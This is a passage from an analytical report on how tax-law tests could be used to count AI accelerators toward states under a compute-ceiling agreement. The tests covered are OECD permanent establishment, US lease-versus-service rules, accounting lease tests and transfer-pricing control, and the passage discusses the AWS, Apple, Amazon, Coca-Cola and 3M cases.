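*The 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (OECD, 2025), adopted on 18 November 2025, left the guidance on servers almost unchanged. It changed only cross-references in the paragraph that distinguishes a website from its server and in the paragraphs on group companies. The objections to the server guidance from the United Kingdom, Chile, Greece, Mexico and Portugal remain, and Chile added a separate reservation on substantial equipment.

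Most of the new text on Article 5 covers extractive industries and people who work from home in another country. A home will generally not be a place of business if the employee works there for less than half of their working time over twelve months. Above that level, an important factor is whether the company has a commercial reason for the employee to be in that state. For example, if an employee works almost entirely from home and serves customers in distant time zones so that the company can offer help around the clock, her home is a permanent establishment. A cloud company could therefore have a presence in a state where it has no chips and one support engineer working from home, but no presence in a state where its subsidiary runs 40,000 chips.

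The update also offers an optional clause for oil, gas and mining. A foreign company has a permanent establishment under this clause once it has worked in the state for an agreed number of days, even without a fixed place of business. The OECD explains that states with finite natural resources will want an adequate share of the resources' value. States that oppose the clause cite the paperwork and the difficulty of calculating profit for a short stay.

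A compute agreement could use the same technique. The parties could agree that an operator is present in a state once it has run, for example, 1,000 accelerators there for 30 days, instead of stretching a general test to fit data centres. This rule would be much easier to apply than the guidance on servers, though the parties would have to negotiate both numbers.

### India's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

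Some host states would rather attract data centres than tax the foreign companies that use them. On 1 February 2026, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047. India's Ministry of Finance (2026), in *Exemption from Minimum Alternate Tax (MAT) to all non-residents who pay tax*, described it as open to "any foreign company that provides cloud services to customers globally" using data centres in India.

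The holiday applies only if the government has approved the foreign company by official notice and the company sells to Indian users through an Indian reseller, according to India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer*. The Indian data-centre operator also needs official approval. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* gives the period as 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047 and notes that the proposal depended on Parliament passing the Finance Bill.

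India would still tax the local companies. Under the proposal, a data-centre operator that belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company could use a "safe harbour", which means the tax office would accept a reported profit of 15 percent of the operator's costs without argument. An operator that spends 100 million dollars a year would report a profit of 15 million. India would tax that profit, but not what the foreign company earns by selling the computing abroad.

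It's hard to say how much tax India would give up. On the OECD's reading, a foreign company that only buys hosting from an Indian operator would usually have no permanent establishment, so India would have little to waive. But companies were evidently worried. Entrepreneur India's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had asked the government to ensure that using Indian data centres would not give foreign cloud providers a permanent establishment. India has also rejected narrow OECD readings of Article 5, including the new conditions for home offices. The tax holiday probably removes a legal risk more than a tax that companies were already paying.

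The Indian government did this to compete for investment. An explainer from its Press Information Bureau describes countries as competing for large data centres while demand for AI compute rises. India gives up possible revenue in return for buildings, jobs and equipment.

Under a compute ceiling, India would lose nothing by waiving its claim to the chips, because the waiver would free part of its allowance. An agreement that sets ceilings should therefore not let a host state leave chips it hosts out of its count, even though tax treaties can safely let a state tax less than they allow.

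### Who has a presence in B

The table applies the OECD's test to the cloud group's 40,000 accelerators in B and to some alternative arrangements. The leasing subsidiary in C owns the accelerators, and the parent in A controls them. A "yes" means the company probably has a permanent establishment in B.

| Arrangement in B | Parent in A | Leasing subsidiary in C | Customer in D |
|---|---|---|---|
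| The parent owns and operates the chips | Yes | No | No |
| The subsidiary in C owns the chips and leases them to the parent, which operates them | Yes | No | No |
| A new local company in B operates the chips and sells hosting to the parent | No | No | No |
| The parent operates the chips, and a customer rents computing by the hour | Yes | No | No |
| A customer leases 1,000 identifiable chips and operates them itself; the parent operates the rest | Yes, for the rest | No | Yes, for the 1,000 |

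The subsidiary in C has no presence in B because it only leases out equipment and has no office in B for doing so. It could send technicians to B without changing this result, provided they worked under the direction and control of the company that leases the chips from it. However, a treaty with a New Zealand-style equipment clause might treat the subsidiary as present.

Renting by the hour leaves the customer without a presence, as with website hosting. A customer that rents enough hours to keep 1,000 chips busy all year may use exactly as much compute as the customer in the last row. The second customer has a presence because it operates particular machines. (Whether a contract is a service or a lease has further consequences in tax law.)

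New contracts change which company has a presence, but in every row 40,000 accelerators are still in B. A compute agreement could therefore count chips by location and use the disposal test to identify the company that must report them and admit inspectors. The test suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on legal title and covers informal arrangements.

Other parts of Article 5 would make a chip count less accurate. The usual six-month minimum would leave out a cluster that a company installed for a single five-month training run. Time spent setting up a place of business doesn't normally count, and the storage exemption could cover a warehouse full of uninstalled chips. The exemption for auxiliary work would make the result depend on the owner's business, so a chip might count if a cloud company owned it but not if a retailer did, even though its computing power is the same.

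The test also gives only a yes or a no, so a single server and a hall with 40,000 accelerators can each be a permanent establishment. Tax law considers size only when allocating profit. The establishment's profit depends on the functions performed there, the assets used and the risks assumed. Loyens & Loeff expect it to be modest where a server's role is limited, and larger where staff are present or the server is part of the core business. B might therefore collect very little tax even if the parent is found to be present there. If a compute agreement first established presence and then divided the chips by a similar analysis, B could host 40,000 accelerators and have only a small fraction of them counted as its own.

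### Whether cloud computing makes the test obsolete

Critics have argued since the early days of online commerce that a physical test no longer fits. Mondaq's *When Does E-Commerce Result In A Permanent Establishment?* pointed out that a company no longer needs a place of business in a country to sell there. HMRC acknowledges that e-commerce strains the traditional definition of a permanent establishment when a company has equipment in a state but no staff. The law firm Ashurst says in *Tax and data centres* that tax authorities struggle to assess data centres under systems designed for brick-and-mortar business. In the running example, the group may have no presence in D under the test if it has only customers there.

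The OECD supports keeping a physical threshold because, in its view, a company without an establishment in a state doesn't take enough part in the state's economic life to owe tax on its profit there. It adds that the tax office would usually have no local accounts to check and no agent to collect from. Some member states reply that service businesses can operate on a large scale without a fixed place, and that local customers could withhold tax from their payments. However, those states were discussing services performed on their territory. In 2008 the OECD recorded that all its members agreed that the use of a service in a state was not enough to let that state tax the provider. That agreement has since weakened, as the negotiations over Amount A show.

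The objection is a good reason not to use equipment to decide where a company's market is, but a much weaker reason not to use it to decide where the equipment itself is. Cloud customers can be far from the chips they use, but the chips still need a building, electricity and cooling, and an AI data centre is a far bigger investment than the web servers that the OECD had in mind in 2003. The Press Information Bureau lists energy systems, cooling infrastructure and long construction times among the features of AI data centres, all of which make a data centre harder to move than a web server. Groups can still choose where to build next, and a count by location would influence that choice. A physical test still suits a count of the chips that a government could inspect or switch off, though any share for D will need a link that doesn't depend on equipment.

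## Classifying the contract: cloud service or equipment lease

A customer in D that leases 1,000 of the cloud group's accelerators and runs them itself has a presence in B, while a customer that buys the same amount of computing by the hour does not. The difference comes from the contract, because a lease gives the customer the machines for a time, while under a service contract the provider keeps them and sells computing. A compute agreement that counts chips by their operator would therefore probably count leased chips toward the customer's state, while chips used under a service contract would stay with the provider's state.

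How a contract is classified can decide which state taxes the payment. Suppose an AI developer in D pays the group's parent in A 100 million dollars a year for computing. If the payment is a fee for a service, it is part of the parent's business profit, which D can usually tax only if the parent has a permanent establishment there. If it is rent for equipment, some treaties let D tax it without one. The treaty between India and the United States allows a tax of up to 10 percent of the gross payment. On the same terms, D could collect 10 million dollars even if the parent made a loss. The developer would normally withhold the tax from its payment to the parent.

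American law also needs the label to decide where income arises. Rent generally arises where the customer uses the property, and a service fee where the provider does the work. (For cloud services, a US proposal would work out the place from the provider's intangible property, personnel and equipment costs, according to EY (2025).)

### The American factors

Section 7701(e) of the US Internal Revenue Code lets the tax authority treat a contract as a lease even if the parties called it a service. A lease is more likely if:

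- the customer physically possesses the property;
- the customer controls it;
- the customer has a significant economic or possessory interest in it;
- the provider wouldn't lose much revenue or face much higher costs if the contract were not performed;
- the provider doesn't also use the property to provide significant services to unrelated customers;
- the total price isn't much higher than the property's rental value.

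No single factor has to be decisive. Courts have also considered whether the provider may replace the property with something comparable, whether it operates the equipment, and whether it charges for work done or for time.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed applying these factors to cloud contracts in *Classification of Cloud Transactions and Transactions Involving Digital Content* (2019). It defined a cloud transaction broadly, as one that gives a customer on-demand network access to hardware, digital content or similar resources. The IRS would classify each transaction wholly as a lease or wholly as a service. It cited a court case about the charter of an ocean-going ship, in which the judges looked for a single label although the taxpayer had split the price into lease and service parts.

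In the proposal's most relevant example for AI, a company pays for computing on servers that the provider reserves for it alone. Exclusive use points towards a lease, but the IRS concluded that this was a service because the provider keeps the servers on its own premises, maintains them, bears the risk of damage, may replace them and charges well above their rental value.

The IRS also asked the public for realistic examples of cloud transactions that would be leases. Nobody supplied one, and the Treasury and the IRS couldn't think of one either. Their final regulations, *Classification of Digital Content Transactions and Cloud Transactions* (2025), therefore dropped the factors and classified every cloud transaction as a service. Their main reasons were that the provider in a typical cloud contract keeps possession and economic control of the servers and can choose which ones to use, and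 that a definite rule is easier to follow and enforce than a list of factors.

In the final version of the dedicated-server example, the servers are now inside the customer's building, and the provider has promised not to use them for anyone else. The contract is still a service, because the provider owns and operates the servers and the customer reaches them through the provider's network. If the provider supplied only a server, without on-demand access to computing, the final regulations would not apply, and the tax authority would go back to section 7701(e).

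The Treasury probably gave up little with this simplification. The IRS had already said in 2019 that industry practice was generally consistent with its proposal, so most companies had no reason to change what they reported. EY's *Treasury releases guidance package on classifying and sourcing digital content* (2025) notes that the regulations apply only to international tax provisions, although the Treasury has asked whether to extend them. The final rule might have been harder to adopt if classifying a contract as a service or a lease had determined whether a country exceeded a limit on AI chips.

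### The accounting test

Company accounts use a different test. Under the international standard, IFRS 16, and its American counterpart, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period. The customer has control if it receives substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and has the right to direct its use.

An asset can be identified by a serial number, or by being the only one the supplier has that could do the job. A share of a larger machine's capacity usually doesn't qualify unless it is physically separate or amounts to nearly all of the capacity. An asset also doesn't qualify if the supplier has the right to substitute another, can do so in practice throughout the period, and would gain from it. Replacing broken parts doesn't count as substitution.

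Directing the use of an asset means deciding how and for what purpose to use it. The customer can do this from another continent while the supplier's technicians maintain the equipment. A ban on certain uses, such as running malware, normally protects the supplier but leaves that decision with the customer.

The accounting test is closer to what a compute agreement needs, partly because it was designed to address a similar incentive. Companies had often kept long leases off their balance sheets to make their debts look smaller, and the new standards required them to include most of those leases. A developer that wanted to keep chips out of its state's total would likewise have a reason to call a lease a service.

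### Equipment royalties and the Amazon cases in India

The state where the customer is based often has the opposite tax interest. The UN model treaty includes payments for the use of "industrial, commercial, or scientific equipment" in its definition of royalties, which the payer's state may tax. The OECD removed equipment from its definition in 1992. The UN version benefits countries whose companies rent machines from abroad more than countries whose companies rent them out, and India's treaty with the United States includes it.

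India's tax office tried to use that clause against the American cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its investigation began with Snapdeal, an Indian online retailer that had paid AWS for hosting and bandwidth without withholding tax. The office then assessed about 12.6 billion rupees of AWS income for two tax years. It didn't claim that AWS had a permanent establishment in India, so the case depended on how to classify the payments. The office argued that Indian customers were paying to use AWS's servers, storage and networking equipment.

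A tax tribunal in 2023 rejected the tax office's claim that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers were paying for the use of equipment. The Delhi High Court dismissed the tax office's appeals on 29 May 2025 in *Commissioner of Income Tax versus Amazon Web Services, Inc*. The judges held that AWS used its own equipment to provide a service, since customers didn't control the hardware and AWS placed none of it at any customer's exclusive disposal. They read "use" narrowly, so a company doesn't pay for the use of equipment merely because its supplier needs equipment to serve it.

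India's domestic definition of an equipment royalty is wider. Since a 2012 amendment, it has not mattered whether the customer possesses or controls the equipment or whether the equipment is in India. But a taxpayer can rely on a treaty when it is more favourable, as AWS did.

The tax office asked for permission to appeal again. In *Commissioner of Income Tax versus Amazon Web Services Inc* (2026), two judges of the Supreme Court of India refused on 4 August 2026, saying only that there was no case for interfering. AWS has therefore won, but a refusal without reasons doesn't normally set a binding precedent on the legal question. Lower bodies have reached the same result in related cases. KPMG's *India* (2026) reports that the tax tribunal in Chennai ruled that an Indian company's payments to its American affiliate, whose data centre was in the United States, were not equipment royalties.

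In the Chennai case, the equipment clause could have let India tax the payment even though the servers never left America, because the India-US treaty generally treats a royalty as arising in the state where the payer is resident. A similar clause would let D tax rent for chips in B.

These rulings are weaker authority for large AI contracts than they first appear. The Delhi High Court considered AWS's standard agreement, which any customer could accept online, and relied on the fact that customers had no hardware at their exclusive disposal. A developer that reserves a whole cluster for years does have such hardware. Describing the fees as rent doesn't settle the matter either. In a case about the retailer Urban Ladder, another Indian court approved a tribunal's description of AWS fees as in the nature of rent for infrastructure, but still held that they weren't royalties.

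### Three contracts

Suppose the cloud group's 40,000 accelerators in B serve customers under three kinds of contract.

The group rents out 15,000 of the chips as virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share physical servers. Customers pay by the hour, and the group decides which chips to use for each job.

Another 5,000 are in a bare-metal cluster, where the customer gets whole physical servers without the group's virtualisation software. An AI developer in D has reserved this cluster for five years at a fixed monthly price. The contract lists the servers, and the group may replace them only for repairs or upgrades that the developer accepts. The group maintains the hardware and refunds the developer for downtime.

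The remaining 20,000 are in a data centre that the group built to the specifications of a second developer in D. That developer has taken all the capacity for the expected life of the chips and must pay even during most outages. The group owns and maintains everything, while the developer decides what to run.

| Test | Hourly virtual machines | Reserved cluster | Dedicated data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
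| Section 7701(e) factors | Service | Probably a service | Uncertain, closer to a lease |
| US regulations of 2025 | Service | Service | Probably a service |
| Accounting test | Service | Lease | Lease |
| Treaty clause on equipment, as the Delhi court read it | No royalty | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case |

The hourly contract gives the same answer under every test. Customers share the servers, can't identify their chips and pay according to use.

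The reserved cluster is harder to classify under section 7701(e). The developer has exclusive use, and five years may cover most of the chips' useful life, so it has a substantial economic interest in them. But the group keeps possession, handles maintenance and loses revenue during outages. If the price is also well above the rental value, the arrangement looks much like the dedicated servers that the IRS treated as a service in 2019. Possession and maintenance matter less under the accounting test. Under that test, the developer has a lease because it gets all the benefits of the listed servers and decides what they do.

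In the dedicated data centre, the fixed payments leave the group with little risk from outages, and only the customer can use the chips. Those facts favour a lease under section 7701(e), although the group's staff occupy the building. The 2025 regulations would probably classify the contract as a service anyway. When a transaction combines a cloud element with others, they classify the whole transaction by its main benefit to the customer. Here that benefit is computing over a network, even if the price also covers a building and electricity.

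Classification could be harder when a cloud company rents its building from a separate landlord. Property investors who lease buildings to cloud companies told the Treasury that its proposed factors might affect how officials classified those leases. A landlord who supplies only the building and power doesn't have the chips, so a compute agreement should classify the building and the chips separately.

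### Why one label miscounts compute

If chips are counted by who operates them, the American rule would assign all 40,000 to A, where the group's parent is based. The accounting test would assign 15,000 to A and 25,000 to D. The two tests therefore give different results for more than half of the chips, mainly those most useful for training a large model.

The American result would be wrong for a ceiling on how much AI each state's companies develop. The second developer could train models on 20,000 accelerators for years without adding any to D's total. A's total would include them, even though the parent in A might know nothing about the models. D's government would have no reason to object, since classifying the contract as a service keeps the chips out of its total.

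A record of control could still list the parent for all 40,000 chips, whatever the contracts are called, because the parent can disconnect either developer. The US export rule of November 2026 applies based on who the customer is, whatever the contract is called, although US tax regulations would classify the rentals it covers as services provided by the data centre.

If states chose their own tests, some chips could be left out and others counted twice. If A used the accounting test and D used the American rule, neither would count the 25,000 chips, and if they swapped tests, both would.

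Adopting the accounting test everywhere would fix this, but the parties could still try to change the label by changing the contract:

- **Substitution.** The group could reserve the right to move the developer to other chips at any time. This would turn the reserved cluster into a service if the group had enough spare chips and would benefit from moving the work. It would do little for the dedicated data centre, since the group would need another 20,000 suitable chips.
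- **Operation.** The group could hand over bare servers and let the developer run them without any on-demand network service. This would take the contract outside the 2025 US regulations, and section 7701(e) could then make it a lease. The developer might train exactly the same model either way.
- **Managed training.** The developer could hire the group to train a model to its specifications, and leave the group to choose the machines and schedule the work. The developer would no longer direct the use of particular chips, so the accounting test would probably find a service, but D's developer would still end up with the model.
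- **Sharing.** Two subsidiaries of the developer could each take half of the cluster's time. Neither would have nearly all of its capacity, so the accounting test might miss the lease. Section 7701(e) handles this better because it looks for other customers that are unrelated.

The most serious gap arises even without clever drafting. The first developer could rent 5,000 accelerators by the hour and keep them running for 90 days, for a total of 10.8 million accelerator-hours. This would count as a service under every test in the table, although it could be a large training run.

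Drafters could avoid much of this by applying a size threshold, such as 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, to customers as well as operators. Use above the threshold by a customer and its related companies would count toward the customer's state, whether the contract is for a cloud service or a lease. Smaller amounts would count toward the provider's state. Customers would try to stay just below the threshold, but providers that bill by use already record much of what inspectors would need.

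Resale would still be a problem. In one example in the final regulations, a company sells access to its software through a foreign subsidiary, which resells it to local customers and handles the invoicing. The regulations treat both sales as services. If an independent reseller stood between the cloud group and a developer, the group's bills might show only the reseller. The standard AWS agreement in the Indian case barred customers from reselling the service, but other providers might not do the same. A compute agreement would therefore need to require resellers to report their large customers too.

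## Finding the owner inside a corporate group

A cloud company and an outside developer bargain against each other, so their contract is usually a fair guide to who pays for what and who takes which risk. But two companies in the same group can sign whatever contract suits the group. In the running example, the leasing subsidiary in C holds title to 50,000 accelerators, while managers at the parent in A decide how the group uses them. Tax authorities face the same problem whenever a group puts a valuable asset into a company in a low-tax state. They look for the economic owner, the company that in substance controls the asset and bears its risks and rewards, even if another company holds legal title.

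### Which company bears the risk

Investors expect a higher return for taking more risk. A group can therefore move profit to C by signing a contract in which its subsidiary there takes the risk. The OECD (2022), in its Transfer Pricing Guidelines, has tax officers test such contracts in six steps:

1. Identify the particular risks that could change the profit. For leased chips, these include weak demand and a faster fall in value than the group expected.
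2. Read the contracts to see which company takes each risk.
3. Find out which company makes the decisions about each risk, which one gains or loses from it, and which could afford the loss.
4. Compare the contract with what the companies do, and check that the company named in it both controls the risk and has the money to bear it.
5. If that company fails either check, assign the risk to a company that passes both.
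6. Set the price that unrelated companies would have agreed if they had divided the risks in this way.

Under paragraph 1.65 of the OECD guidelines, a company controls a risk only if its people are able to decide whether to take it on and how to respond to it later, and actually make those decisions. A board in C that signs papers prepared in A doesn't control the risk, even if it keeps detailed minutes.

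The guidelines also include an example much like the chip lease. One company owns a piece of equipment, a second chose to buy it, and a third finds the customers and decides how to use it. The owner isn't capable of making either decision, so it controls neither the investment risk nor the risk that the equipment stands idle. Both decisions matter for tax because both affect profit, but for a compute ceiling, the company that decides how to use the equipment matters much more than the one that chose to buy it.

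The six steps leave groups some room to plan. Under paragraph 1.94 of the OECD guidelines, the company named in the contract keeps the risk if it has real control and enough money, even if another company in the group also exercises control. Under paragraph 1.98, tax officers look for the company with the most control only if the named company fails that test. The group could therefore hire a few experienced managers in C to approve purchases and leases, while the parent still made most of the decisions. People still disagree about how much control is enough. HMRC's *INTM485023*, a page of guidance for British tax inspectors, describes the analysis of risk as an area of much debate since 2017.

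### What C earns for paying for the chips

Suppose the subsidiary in C buys its 50,000 chips for 2 billion euros, or 40,000 euros each, and leases them to the parent. The chips earn 300 million euros a year after depreciation. The contract assigns all the risk to the subsidiary, so the subsidiary reports all 300 million as its profit.

Tax officers then find that managers in A chose the chips, set the rent and decide what to do when demand falls. C's staff only assess whether the parent can repay the money. C is therefore close to a lender and earns a lender's return, which at 5 percent is 100 million a year. The other 200 million belongs to the parent. If the tax rate is 5 percent in C and 25 percent in A, the correction costs the group 40 million a year in extra tax.

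C might earn even less. Kroll's *OECD Releases 2022 Update to Its Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022) explains that a company that funds an investment but controls none of the important risks, including the financial ones, may earn only a risk-free return. The rule targets the "cash box", a company in a low-tax state with money but hardly any staff. The table assumes a risk-free rate of 2 percent, and its last row shows a year in which the chips make a loss.

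| What C does | Result from the chips (million euros) | C's share | Parent's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controls all the risks | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Funds the chips and controls only the financing risk | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Funds the chips and controls no risk | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Funds the chips and controls only the financing risk | −100 | 100 | −200 |

The OECD method corrects only how the money is divided, so C holds legal title to the chips in every row. Dividing the chips in the same proportion would make little sense, because in the second row it would credit C with about 16,700 chips even though nobody in C decides what they run.

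A compute agreement could adopt the underlying idea without the arithmetic by giving no weight to a company that only supplies money. Richardson and colleagues did this in their review of data centres, where they didn't count a company as an operator if it supplied only finance or hardware.

### Patents, leases and the ownership tests

Groups can move patents, software and trademarks even more easily than chips, because a transfer needs only a signature. For these intangible assets, the OECD guidelines list five functions that tax officers should trace, which tax lawyers call the DEMPE functions: development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation. Other companies in the group may perform these functions or bear the related risks, and under paragraph 6.66 those that bear the risks must receive payment for doing so. A legal owner that does none of this work keeps little of the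 profit.

The list is useful to a drafter because it breaks control into tasks that leave records. For a chip cluster, these might be scheduling jobs, granting and withdrawing access, holding the encryption keys and shutting the machines down. Inspectors could identify who does each task and where they work. But the tasks may be done in different states. D has 30 percent of the group's staff, and if some of them grant access while managers in A set the schedule, the agreement has to specify which task determines the count.

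American tax law uses the "benefits and burdens" test to distinguish leases of equipment from sales, while Section 7701(e) helps to distinguish leases from services. In *Grodt & McKay Realty* (1981), a case about cattle, the US Tax Court listed the test's main factors, including who holds title and possession, who pays the property taxes, who bears the loss if something happens to the property, and who profits from using and selling it. Under IRS guidelines from 2001 on leases financed mainly with borrowed money, the owner should keep at least 20 percent of the cost at risk, and the equipment should be worth at least 20 percent of its cost when the lease ends. A long lease of chips could easily fail the second condition.

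Suppose the parent leases C's chips and schedules every job on them. If the lease covers the chips' whole useful life, and the parent has to pay whatever happens and can buy them at the end for one euro, the parent has probably bought the chips with what is in effect a loan from C. If C instead takes the chips back after two years and bears any fall in their value, C is probably still the owner.

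| Test applied to the 100,000 accelerators | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal title | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Benefits and burdens, two-year lease | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Benefits and burdens, lease for life with a one-euro purchase | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of use within the group | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The benefits-and-burdens test depends on who stands to gain or lose money, so the group can change the result by changing the length of the lease. Control of use is harder to change, since the group would have to let someone else run the chips.

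None of these tests assigns anything to D, because they compare only companies within the group. They leave out the two developers in D that have taken 25,000 of the chips in B under long contracts. A control rule would therefore have to check for a large outside customer before looking for the controlling company within the group.

### How much profit still reaches low-tax states

The OECD tightened its rules on risk and funding in the BEPS project, which ended in 2015. Estimates of profit shifting since then give some idea of how well the method works.

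*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) compared the profits of foreign-owned and local firms with the wages they paid. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms reported about 8 euros of profit for every euro of wages, and local firms about 0.50. The researchers assumed that foreign-owned firms would have had the local ratio without profit shifting, so they treated about 7.50 of the 8 euros as shifted. The 2018 paper estimated that groups shifted close to 40 percent of multinational profits to tax havens, and the version published in 2022 put the share at 36 percent.

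Gidron, Wier and Zucman extended the series in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. Shifted profit rose from 616 billion dollars in 2015 to 1,038 billion in 2023, but its share of all foreign profits (those a group reports outside its home state) fell from 36 to 34 percent. The share had grown by 0.7 percentage points a year over the previous decades, so even a small fall reverses the trend. But American groups account for the entire fall since 2018. Their share dropped from over 50 percent to 41 percent after the United States cut its corporate tax rate and passed new rules against shifting. Among other groups, the share rose from 27 to 31 percent. If the OECD's stricter tests of control had caused the overall fall, the share should have fallen among those groups too.

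Critics dispute the size of these estimates. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that the method leaves intangible assets out of a firm's capital, so profit from a patent in a low-tax state automatically looks shifted. Gidron and colleagues answer that differences in physical capital, industry and research spending do not explain the high profits. This answers only part of the objection, because a patent can earn money in a state where nobody did the research. Whether to call that money shifted depends on whether the company there really owns the patent, which the wage comparison can't establish.

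Double counting is another problem. *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises* (Blouin and Robinson, 2019) examines how researchers count the same income again when one subsidiary owns another. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*, correcting this cut one researcher's estimate of the US tax loss in 2012 from 77–111 billion dollars to 10–32 billion. Gidron and colleagues use different data, which they say do not have this fault. A compute registry could easily double count in the same way. If the parent reported the group's 100,000 chips and the subsidiary in C also reported its own 50,000, adding the two returns would give 150,000.

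Other research suggests that profit shifting is substantial however it is measured. In *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies*, Fuest, Greil and colleagues found from the country-by-country reports of more than 3,600 groups that shifting saves them 39 billion euros in tax a year. For all large multinationals, they estimate the saving at 162 billion euros, or 12 percent of the tax those groups pay. *Measurement Matters* (2025) argues that studies based only on the profits in company accounts may underestimate shifting. However, in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, Forstater (2018) warns that readers may mistake the share of shifted profit for revenue that governments could gain.

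These figures probably overstate the difficulty for chips. Much of the shifting involves intangible assets, which have no location and often no market price, whereas rental prices for accelerators are public. But the figures also include much profit that groups report in low-tax states within the rules. A group that puts enough real decision-makers in C can pass the OECD's test and keep the profit there.

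Reported profit is also a poor guide to where chips are. In the cloud group, for example, C reports all 300 million euros from the leased chips before any correction, although 40,000 of the 50,000 chips are in B. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, say it is unclear how the location of data centres translates into the revenue and profit that American subsidiaries report, or how far internal prices affect those figures. They make the point about location in passing, in a paper on US economic growth, and do not test it. The largest providers also don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services in their accounts.

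### Apple and Amazon in court

The European Commission first asked Ireland about its tax rulings in June 2013, and the case about Apple's profits ended in September 2024. Two Apple companies, incorporated in Ireland but not tax resident there, held licences to use the group's intellectual property outside the Americas. Each had a branch in Ireland. *European Commission v Ireland* (Lyons, 2025) reports that their head offices had no premises or staff and were not in any country. In rulings in 1991 and 2007, Ireland had approved a method that left the profit from the licences outside the Irish branches.

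In 2016 the Commission decided that this profit belonged to the branches and ordered Ireland to recover the tax, which it estimated at 13 billion euros. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission hadn't tried to show that the branches controlled the licences. The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, disagreed in *Commission v Ireland* (2024). It accepted that the Commission had separately found that the head offices performed no active or critical functions for the licences and that the branches performed many.

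The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Tax rulings* (2024) explains that Irish law required officials to compare each branch with other parts of the same company, such as its head office, and not with a parent in the United States. The judgment therefore doesn't show that Apple's Irish branches had more control than the managers in California. Ireland had argued that Apple made all its strategic decisions about the intellectual property in America.

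A compute agreement shouldn't copy that comparison between a branch and its head office. Suppose the leasing subsidiary had no staff at its head office in C and ran the 40,000 chips in B through a branch. The comparison would assign the chips to B, even if managers in A scheduled every job. A rule meant to find who controls the chips has to compare people across the whole group.

The Court's approach to evidence is more useful. It held that the two Apple companies should have produced their contracts and powers of attorney during the Commission's investigation if they wanted to prove that directors in California made the decisions. Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules against Apple in landmark State aid case* adds that the Commission could cite a function's absence from the board minutes to argue that the board had not performed it. Lyons doubts that the Court established the facts. One of the branches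 had no employees until 2012, and the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended sending the case back to the General Court.

Still, a group has the records and the inspectors don't, so a deadline for producing them seems fair. Under a ceiling, the agreement would also have to ensure that missing records never lower a count, or a group might prefer to withhold them.

Amazon won both of its main cases about Luxembourg. In 2005 and 2006 its American parent transferred the rights to its European technology and brands to a subsidiary there. Amazon valued the rights at about 255 million dollars, while the IRS valued them at roughly 3.5 billion. The Tax Court rejected the IRS's method in 2017. A federal appeals court agreed in 2019, holding that the rules then in force didn't cover assets that a company can't sell separately, such as its culture of innovation.

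In the European case, the Commission objected to the royalties that Amazon's Luxembourg operating company paid to a partnership that held the rights but had no staff. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in December 2023 because the Commission had applied OECD guidelines that Luxembourg had not written into its law. Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024), a law firm's commentary, explains that EU states remain free to define taxable income and that Ireland lost because it had misapplied its own law. If a compute treaty left the definition of control to a separate guidance document, a state could likewise argue that the guidance didn't bind it.

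### Coca-Cola and 3M

The Coca-Cola case is about how much profit foreign companies in the group could keep from making syrup, and how much they owed the American parent for its trademarks and formulas. Coca-Cola and the IRS had used a calculation from a 1996 agreement that covered earlier years. For 2007 to 2009, the IRS dropped that calculation and compared the foreign companies with independent Coca-Cola bottlers, as Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Weighs Coca-Cola IRS Clash Over Transfer Pricing Methodology Change-Up* explains. This added about 9 billion dollars to the parent's income. The Tax Court largely upheld the change in a 240-page opinion in 2020 and entered its final decision in August 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola’s $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*.

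Coca-Cola has paid 6 billion dollars in tax and interest and could owe another 14 billion (Bloomberg Tax, *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win*, 2026). Its appeal was due for oral argument in late June 2026, almost seventeen years after the last of the three disputed tax years ended (Bloomberg Tax, *Coca-Cola, IRS Face Off in Tax Appeal With Huge Stakes for Both*, 2026).

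Brazilian law limited the royalties that 3M's subsidiary in Brazil could pay to its American parent, but the IRS taxed the parent as if it had received the full amount. In October 2025, a federal appeals court reversed the Tax Court and held that the IRS could not reallocate royalties that the subsidiary was legally barred from paying, as Bloomberg Tax's *3M Case Marks Pathway for Coca-Cola’s Transfer Pricing Victory* (2025) explains. Part of the Coca-Cola dispute depends on the same kind of Brazilian limit.

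Host states can restrict control over chips in a similar way. If B's law barred the group from using its data centre for customers abroad, or required a local official to approve large jobs, the parent would own the subsidiary but couldn't freely direct the chips. Under a ceiling, the chips should probably still count toward A unless B's restrictions work in practice, because a friendly government could pass such a law just to lower A's count.

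### A quicker test of control

Control is a better basis than legal title for a ceiling on what each state's companies can develop, because a contract between A and C does not change who runs the chips. But control takes a long time to prove. The Commission and the IRS could demand company records, and their cases still lasted a decade or more. A tax office can wait because it can collect the money later with interest. But by the time a court decided who had controlled a cluster in B, the developer would have trained its model and the chips would be obsolete.

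Statisticians use a much faster rule. Gidron and colleagues follow European guidelines that classify a firm as foreign if foreign investors own more than half of its voting shares. The guidelines define control as the ability to set a company's general policy by choosing its directors. With this rule, inspectors would need only the group's ownership records to assign all 100,000 chips to A. The American AI Diffusion Framework used a similar shortcut, counting everything that a parent and its subsidiaries owned.

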